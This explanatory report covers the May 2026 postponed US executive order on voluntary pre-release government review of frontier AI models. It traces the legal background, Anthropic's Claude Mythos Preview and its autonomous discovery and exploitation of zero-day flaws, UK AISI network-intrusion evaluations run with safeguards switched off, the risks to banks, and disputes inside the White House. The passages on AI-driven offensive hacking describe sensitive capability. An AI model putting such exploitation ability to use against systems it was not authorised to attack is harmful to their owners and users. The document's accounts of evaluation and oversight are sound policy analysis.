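# Trump's postponed AI executive order of May 2026 and its plan for voluntary review of frontier models

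## Background: the cancelled signing and US policy on frontier AI before it

On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft only the day before, and that some executives were already in the air. The unsigned text (the May draft) would have set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers could have given the government access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities for up to 90 days before wider release. The immediate concern was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed officials and banks that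 April. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version (the June order), which cut the access period to 30 days.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

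An executive order is a written directive by which a president sets policy, chiefly for the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or grants a general power to issue such orders, though presidents have issued them since George Washington. As Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on powers that Congress has delegated by statute.

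A president can usually direct federal agencies by executive order. He can tell the Treasury to convene a working group, or the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, to design a test, as long as the agency has the money and legal authority. But to compel a private company to do something it doesn't want to do, a president nearly always needs a statute.

The standard case on the limits of presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because it found no statute or constitutional provision that authorised the seizure. It also noted that Congress had earlier rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes. In a concurring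 opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and at its "lowest ebb" when the act conflicts with the will of Congress.

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI, so an order forcing developers to submit their models for review would have raised the question of which statute allowed it. Presidents can sometimes use an older law. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets a president demand priority for defence contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat-processing plants running during the pandemic, and Joe Biden relied on it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their work.

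Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invokes "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general terms and names no statute as a source of power over developers. Its instructions are addressed to cabinet secretaries and agency heads, and most of them have a deadline of 30 or 60 days. Under the standard closing provisions, those instructions depend on available funding. The provisions also give outside parties no right they could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order alone if officials kept a model longer than 30 days.

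The president also decides whether an order is issued at all. Under a procedure John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the Office of Management and Budget, which collects comments from interested agencies, and then to the Justice Department, which checks its legality. The White House staff secretary makes sure that the relevant people around the president support the text before it reaches him. Richards reports that agencies commonly go through at least three drafts, and that presidents are rarely directly involved in settling the wording. But a White House faces no legal penalty for skipping these steps, and a president need not sign the resulting draft. The president who signed an order can also revoke it, and generally so can any successor.

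### Testing, notification and licensing

Much of the dispute over the May draft was about how involved the government would be before a model's release. Participants in the debate often conflated three different arrangements.

In testing by agreement, officials examine a model with its developer's consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a new office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after public release and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Companies that did not sign a memorandum could keep releasing models as before.

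Biden's 2023 order made notification a legal duty for developers of very large models, who had to report on their training plans, security measures and safety test results. They did not have to hand over the model or wait for an answer before releasing it.

Licensing, or preclearance, keeps a product off the market until the government permits it. American drug makers, for example, must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell a new medicine.

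The three approaches differ in what happens to a developer that refuses to take part. If testing is voluntary, the developer breaks no law. If the developer has a duty to notify, it breaks the law by not notifying, but the release is still lawful. If the developer needs a license, it may not release the product.

The May draft made testing voluntary. A developer could ask the government whether its model passed the threshold and could then choose to share it early. The drafters added a clause stating that the section did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and Trump kept it in the June order. The clause does not mention notification, but neither the draft nor the order requires developers to notify the government. Even so, a company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill, may find a request hard to refuse, and critics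 of the draft feared that such pressure would turn a voluntary scheme into licensing.

### Federal policy from 2023 to May 2026

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). In section 4.2, he told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One example in the definition was the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the same ability that led Trump's staff to prepare the May 2026 draft.

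The reports were to cover three things:

- training activity, planned or under way, and the protections around it
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters of the trained model) and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department settled on better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers can estimate that figure before training starts. The May draft and the June order instead rely on a classified test of what a model can do, and the NSA director decides which models qualify, so a developer may not know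 whether its model qualifies until it asks.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one of many rescissions in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A separate order he signed on 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is easy to mistake for the revocation. In it, Trump told his advisers to find and undo agency actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of American AI dominance, and to write an action plan within 180 days. At the signing, Trump asked David Sacks, the venture investor he had just brought in as AI and crypto czar, whether the order would take the country to the forefront. Sacks replied, "Absolutely," and added, "We got to win," according to Leo Schwartz in The Information.

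The revocation ended the order behind the reporting duty but left voluntary testing in place. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of earlier censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

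The administration meanwhile turned to the states, some of which had passed their own AI laws. In 2025 Congress dropped a moratorium on such laws from its tax-and-spending bill, and later left a similar provision out of the annual defence bill. Trump then tried to override them by executive order, dated 11 December 2025 on the administration's own site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *White House Issues "One Rule" Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation*, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to look into withholding federal grants from states with laws he disliked. He also sought action from the federal communications and trade regulators, and asked his officials to draft a bill for Congress.

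WilmerHale's lawyers concluded that the December order had no immediate and direct effect on states or companies. Federal law can override state law, but usually only after Congress has legislated on the subject or given an agency the power to make rules on it. Trump could use his administration's lawyers and grant-makers to put pressure on others, but he could not strike down Colorado's AI Act by executive order.

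CAISI, by contrast, signed more agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026, sixteen days before the cancelled ceremony, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

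That made five developers with agreements for government testing before release. Neither announcement mentions Meta, whose leaders were on the guest list for 21 May. Because these agreements already existed, the scheme in the May draft was less of a departure than some of its opponents suggested. Legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein say it extends the CAISI arrangement "largely by bolting on a coordination function". But the draft would also have had the NSA decide which models counted, and given officials a part in choosing the trusted partners, such as power grid operators or banks, that would get a model before the public did.

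### Who held which office in May 2026

No single department was responsible for frontier AI policy. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, coordinated the many agencies that had a stake in it. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of those months. Sean Cairncross was national cyber director, the president's chief official for cybersecurity policy. Kevin Hassett ran the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy in the White House. He had proposed an FDA-style review of AI models, as AlterNet's *Trump admin delay pulls back the curtain* notes. That put him closer to licensing than any of his colleagues.

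Three cabinet members mattered most. AI policy was not an obvious part of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's job, but he became involved because of the threat to the banks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had "privately expressed alarm" at the slow pace of work on the issue. Lutnick, at Commerce, was responsible for CAISI. Pete Hegseth headed the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War and which includes the NSA. The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*, citing Politico's reporting, lists Hegseth among the officials who feared that too little regulation would let rivals exploit American models.

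Sacks had left the job of AI czar two months before the cancelled signing, though some accounts of it describe him as still holding the post. He had worked as a special government employee, a status that allows no more than 130 days of work in twelve months. On 26 March 2026 he said that he had reached that limit, as Nandita Bose reported for Reuters. He then became co-chair, with Michael Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gives advice and has no authority over agencies. Its first members, listed in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), included Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. When Sacks telephoned Trump on the morning of 21 May, he was therefore an outside adviser with no formal part in clearing the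 order.

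## AI discovery of software flaws and the alarm in the banks

Worry about zero-days led to the May draft. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Most begin as ordinary programming mistakes, and some remain in widely used code for decades before anyone notices.

### From flaw to exploit to patch

People find such mistakes by reading the code, or by feeding a program strange inputs until it crashes. To use a mistake in an attack, the attacker must also write an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to take control of the machine, for example, or get access to its data. The gap between finding a mistake and writing an exploit "has always slowed attackers", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. Someone who finds a mistake and wants it fixed tells the software's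 maker privately. The maker then publishes a patch, which everyone who runs the software has to install.

Installing a patch can take weeks or months, and the patch makes the wait more dangerous because anyone can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Security researchers call a flaw that is known but not yet fixed everywhere an N-day. Turning an N-day into a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account that Anthropic published when it announced Mythos on 7 April. Mythos could do it faster and more cheaply, with no human help after the first instruction.

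Software maintainers can use the same speed. A developer can run the model on new code before release, or on old code that nobody has read in years, and fix the flaws it finds. Fuzzers, which bombard a program with random inputs and record the crashes, offer a precedent. When researchers first used them on a large scale, some feared that they would help attackers. They did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models "eventually". Before then, they warn, attackers could have the advantage if AI companies are careless in releasing their models.

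*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) summarises an argument by the writer Drew Breunig. In tests, Mythos achieved more when the testers paid for more computing, so Breunig reasoned that to secure a system, its owner must spend more on looking for flaws than attackers do. This leaves out the cost of repair. A bank has to patch every machine while keeping payments running, because an attacker needs only one machine that still has a flaw.

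If defenders get a model some months before attackers have anything similar, they can look for flaws and patch them in the meantime. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos for this reason, and the May draft provided for early access for trusted partners for the same reason. The draft also provided for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs.

### Anthropic's account of Mythos

Anthropic's researchers tested Mythos mainly on zero-days, or flaws that nobody knew about, because the model was already scoring near the top of their older benchmarks. Zero-days also rule out the possibility that the model is recalling the flaw from its training data.

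The team put each program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and produced either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. Each copy of the model worked on a different file so that the team didn't receive hundreds of reports of the same mistake. Another copy then judged whether a reported flaw was real and important. Most of the published examples are errors in how programs handle memory, partly because existing software can confirm such errors automatically.

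After about a month, the team had found thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. It reported that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

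The best-known examples vary in how dangerous they are. One is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But Carlini and colleagues do not class it as critical and think it would be hard to exploit. Mythos also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but failed to build a working exploit for it.

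It is less clear how many of the thousands of flaws are as serious as the model rated them. Contractors had checked 198 of the reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. If the rest are similar, Anthropic had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. However, Anthropic sends its most severe reports to the contractors first, so the 198 may not be typical.

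By 7 April software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic published few details. The low share also shows that the model was finding flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report. Once the full report is out, outsiders can use the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic already had the report in April. Until then, the fingerprint proves nothing about the report's contents, as the researchers point out.

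In the researchers' tests, Mythos was far better at exploiting software flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, had since fixed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. They used a test version of the browser without its usual outer layers of protection, so the result does not mean that Mythos found 181 ways into an ordinary user's computer. In another test, they ran models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

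Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. This was a problem for policymakers, because any company improving a programming assistant might also be making it better at hacking. Users did not need much skill either. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

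### The British tests and the charge of exaggeration

Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results. The most useful outside check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body separate from the American institute that became CAISI. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published that April, AISI first tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

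Such exercises test one skill at a time. A real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on another simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents a network with industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

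AISI cautioned that Mythos began each attempt with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once inside, but could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first result, completing The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A newer version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a government that tested only at launch would have missed the improvement.

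AISI also tracks the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time within a fixed computing budget, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. The exact figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos completed all six every time. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or a new, faster rate.

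Critics who thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger could find some support in these tests. Tom Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos posed the fundamental threat that Anthropic described, since AISI could not show that the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported that the company had been accused more generally of overhyping a technology that it sells, while competing closely with OpenAI.

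The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote on 13 May, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and already on general release. He linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. If these comparisons are right, Anthropic had overstated how special Mythos was, and keeping that one model from the public would have given defenders only a few extra weeks. That strengthens the case for a policy that covers every developer, which the May draft attempted.

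The evidence available that spring, including Anthropic's own comparisons and AISI's separate tests, supported the claim that AI had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. There was no comparable evidence that a model could bring down a large, well-run bank.

### Project Glasswing and the White House objection

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would offer Mythos to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing, rather than make it generally available. The launch partners were mostly companies whose products other companies depend on: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, together with the Linux Foundation. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

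Anthropic reasoned that these organisations' systems make up a large share of what attackers target worldwide, so one repair at Microsoft or in Linux protects many users. It expected that other developers would soon have similar models and that some of those developers might be less careful. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain code that big companies use for free.

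Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Reuters that once his team had access to Mythos, it spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use the model before starting to look for bugs. In late April, Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private online forum had got hold of Mythos without permission, and Anthropic said it was looking into the matter.

Anthropic then proposed to admit about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to around 120. On 29 April The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. According to AFP's summary of that report, officials had security concerns and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the additional companies without slowing down the government's own use. An unnamed administration official confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes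 Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. "Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and talks with the government about bringing in more organisations were continuing, the spokesperson said.

These accounts describe an objection but do not mention a legal order behind it. Still, three weeks before the cancelled signing, officials were already trying to influence which companies could use a private firm's model. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, had gone further on Fox News on 10 April, saying that Anthropic had agreed to delay the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, though it had been discussing the model with officials before the announcement. Whichever account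 is more accurate, Hassett was describing something close to voluntary preclearance before anyone had published a draft order.

### Why the banks looked exposed

None of the examples Anthropic published came from a bank's own systems. The alarm in finance was an inference from how banks are built, including their technology. Large banks run modern applications on top of decades-old software. Reuters' *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026) quotes security researcher Costin Raiu, who thought a model like Mythos "would have a field day" with certain IBM systems that banks still use. Old code has had more time to accumulate mistakes, and sometimes its supplier has stopped issuing patches.

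Banks also buy from the same suppliers. Naresh Raheja, a consultant who used to work for a federal bank regulator, told Reuters that many of them use identical products for tasks such as checking customers' identities and processing transactions. A flaw in one of these products exposes every bank that uses it. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, noted that payment systems depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software. Spain's central bank, the Banco de España (2026), described how this could become a crisis. Attackers could exploit a shared component at many institutions at once, and if that component is part of the payment system, people and companies may temporarily be unable to pay each other.

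Central bankers treated software flaws as a matter of financial stability because a bank that loses its computers for even a day may leave other banks waiting for money they have already promised to someone else.

By May, JPMorgan Chase was a named partner, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access to Mythos, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). Unnamed people familiar with the work said that Mythos was finding several hundred to several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity. Because the model was good at combining minor flaws into a serious one, banks had to fix in days what they might previously have left for weeks. Some banks expected to take systems offline more often as a result.

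These reports suggest a large backlog of repairs more than an imminent collapse. They come from anonymous sources, and neither the banks nor Anthropic confirmed them. But they fit what Anthropic had found elsewhere, where there were also too few people and too little time to apply the fixes.

Mythos was expensive for smaller banks, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output, five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model. One of Reuters' sources said that small banks also lacked the computing capacity to use it. They relied on what the large banks told them. Officials had reason to care about both small and large banks because a shared supplier can connect them.

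### What finance officials did in April and May

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, lists the chief executives summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering, which made it easier to convene them at short notice.

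Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were preparing for them. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system as a whole and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

Earlier in the year the Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses", but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on ruling out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court, so when Mythos appeared, one part of the government was in litigation with the company while another urgently wanted access to the model.

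Amodei met Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, at the White House on Friday 17 April. Sources briefed on the meeting told Axios that Bessent joined them (*Scoop*, 2026). Both sides confirmed the meeting and called it productive. The White House said they had discussed ways of working together and "the balance between advancing innovation and ensuring safety". Before the meeting, two sources had told Axios that an agreement to give the Treasury and other agencies access to Mythos might come soon.

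One administration official complained that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", but admitted that it was working. Another said every agency except the Department of War wanted to use the company's products. Trump seemed uninvolved. When reporters asked him about the meeting that day, he answered, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

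A person familiar with Bessent's thinking told Axios that Bessent saw a role for government even though Anthropic was a private company. Bessent later helped revive the order after Trump called off the signing.

Regulators abroad moved almost as quickly. The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reports that finance officials issued a series of warnings the following week, when they gathered in Washington for the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings. Meanwhile, banks without the model were trying to get it.

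On 15 May, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They wrote that the best AI models could already do more than a skilled human practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to patch more quickly and keep closer track of software from suppliers. They told firms how to apply existing rules, which already require banks to plan for disruption, and did not impose new ones.

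On 18 May, three days before Trump was due to sign the order, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board on the weaknesses Mythos had found. The board coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the board and the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing. Reuters said in *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* that it could not immediately confirm the report.

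American and foreign bank regulators could tell a bank to patch its systems, but they had no say over when an AI company released a model or who received it first. Until then the Treasury had dealt with those questions through meetings and persuasion.

### The evidence since May

In September Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in the attacks that people had feared. Supporters of early access for defenders had hoped for roughly this result, though it does not prove that early access caused it. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected attacks to increase, because attackers were freer than defenders to let AI systems act without supervision.

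Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining software written for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They were using known weaknesses to break into organisations that had neglected basic precautions, but faster and in greater numbers than before. Reviewing a few top models before release is aimed at what those models might add to the threat, and would do little, at least directly, to stop attacks of this kind.

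AISI's latest results give an idea of how much that could be. Since April the institute had built harder test networks with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company network whose security design experts had reviewed, and the testers left no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168.

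Eight months earlier, the best model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a much weaker network, so AISI had now largely, but not fully, answered the critics who said that nobody had tested these models against decent security. The testers switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Once again, no defenders were watching the network.

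The absence of defenders may matter a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security testing company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on average on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored almost the same on evasion tasks, at 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could put real systems at risk, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had said before the model's release that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating, the level at which a model can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human intervention.

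## How the order was drafted, from an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary scheme

White House staff were working on AI security before Anthropic announced Mythos. In February 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said his office was developing a policy framework to build security into American AI systems, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). By early May the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of the two sources for the plan in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said the work had begun before Mythos. The tests would have covered only government use of AI, but after Mythos officials also began to discuss checks on models before public release.

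In the last week of April, Cairncross's office held two meetings about the security risks of advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. White House officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. On 4 May The New York Times reported that Trump was considering an order to create a working group of officials and technology executives. The group would design an oversight system, possibly including a formal government review of new models. According to the summary in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Sources at the leading AI companies said their companies were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

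Mitchell (2026) reported on 7 May, in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, that White House staff had worked on several drafts and that officials disagreed about how strict the vetting should be. Some wanted to make review before release a condition of government contracts, which would have affected only companies that wanted federal business. Her sources said that officials were worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks before the November midterm elections. An industry source thought the orders could also help the administration in Congress, because talk of compulsory vetting had made Democrats more willing to negotiate over its proposed federal AI law.

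### "Just like an FDA drug"

On Wednesday 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order on new models. He said models that might create vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

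The comparison alarmed the industry because it implied licensing, and testing a new drug takes years. Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta help fund. He told Politico that if one company got approval and a competitor had to wait weeks or months, the effect on competition could be huge.

Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, responded that night on X, which she had joined only the week before. Without naming Hassett, she wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and that "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" would lead the safe deployment of powerful technology. The next day a senior White House official told Politico that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit", that the White House wanted partnership with companies, and that only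 "one or two people" were intent on regulation (*White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*, 2026). The context does little to change Hassett's meaning. He had hedged about whether there would be an order, but he had plainly said that developers should prove a model safe before releasing it.

Hassett retreated on Monday 11 May. He told CNBC that nobody at the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Bloomberg's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). But he also said in the interview that officials were working with companies to make sure new models would not cause extreme harm once released, and that Trump might still decide existing arrangements were good enough. Hassett had dropped the idea of an approval agency but not of checking models before release, which was close to what the May draft would contain.

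David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, also answered Hassett on Fox Business. He argued that Chinese models and models that others could train would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, whatever American companies did. "We need to take steps now to harden our systems," he said, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. If he was right about the timing, holding back an American model would protect the country only briefly. But his argument also supports giving defenders early access, as the May draft would have done, so his stated concern in early May was compatible with much of the draft.

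### Commerce or the intelligence agencies

Officials were also fighting over who should test the models. Cairncross's office proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. Commerce Department officials objected because they already had CAISI. The Washington Post article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quoted one person who called the dispute a "knife fight". The article appeared as Trump was preparing to leave for China.

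Part of the case for Commerce was that CAISI had a working evaluation system and staff with advanced degrees in AI, according to the Post's sources as quoted in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* adds that Commerce officials thought companies would be less willing to share models with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. That account needs some caution because the article wrongly says the May draft gave CAISI a formal mandate and imposed reporting duties on developers.

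The intelligence agencies could offer deep knowledge of hacking and foreign adversaries, but they also had their own interest in early access. One official told Politico that part of the aim was to let the agencies study and exploit the new models before Russia and China knew what the models could do. This could conflict with the order's purpose, because an agency that wants to use a flaw against a foreign target has a reason to leave it unpatched, while a hospital or bank needs the patch as soon as possible.

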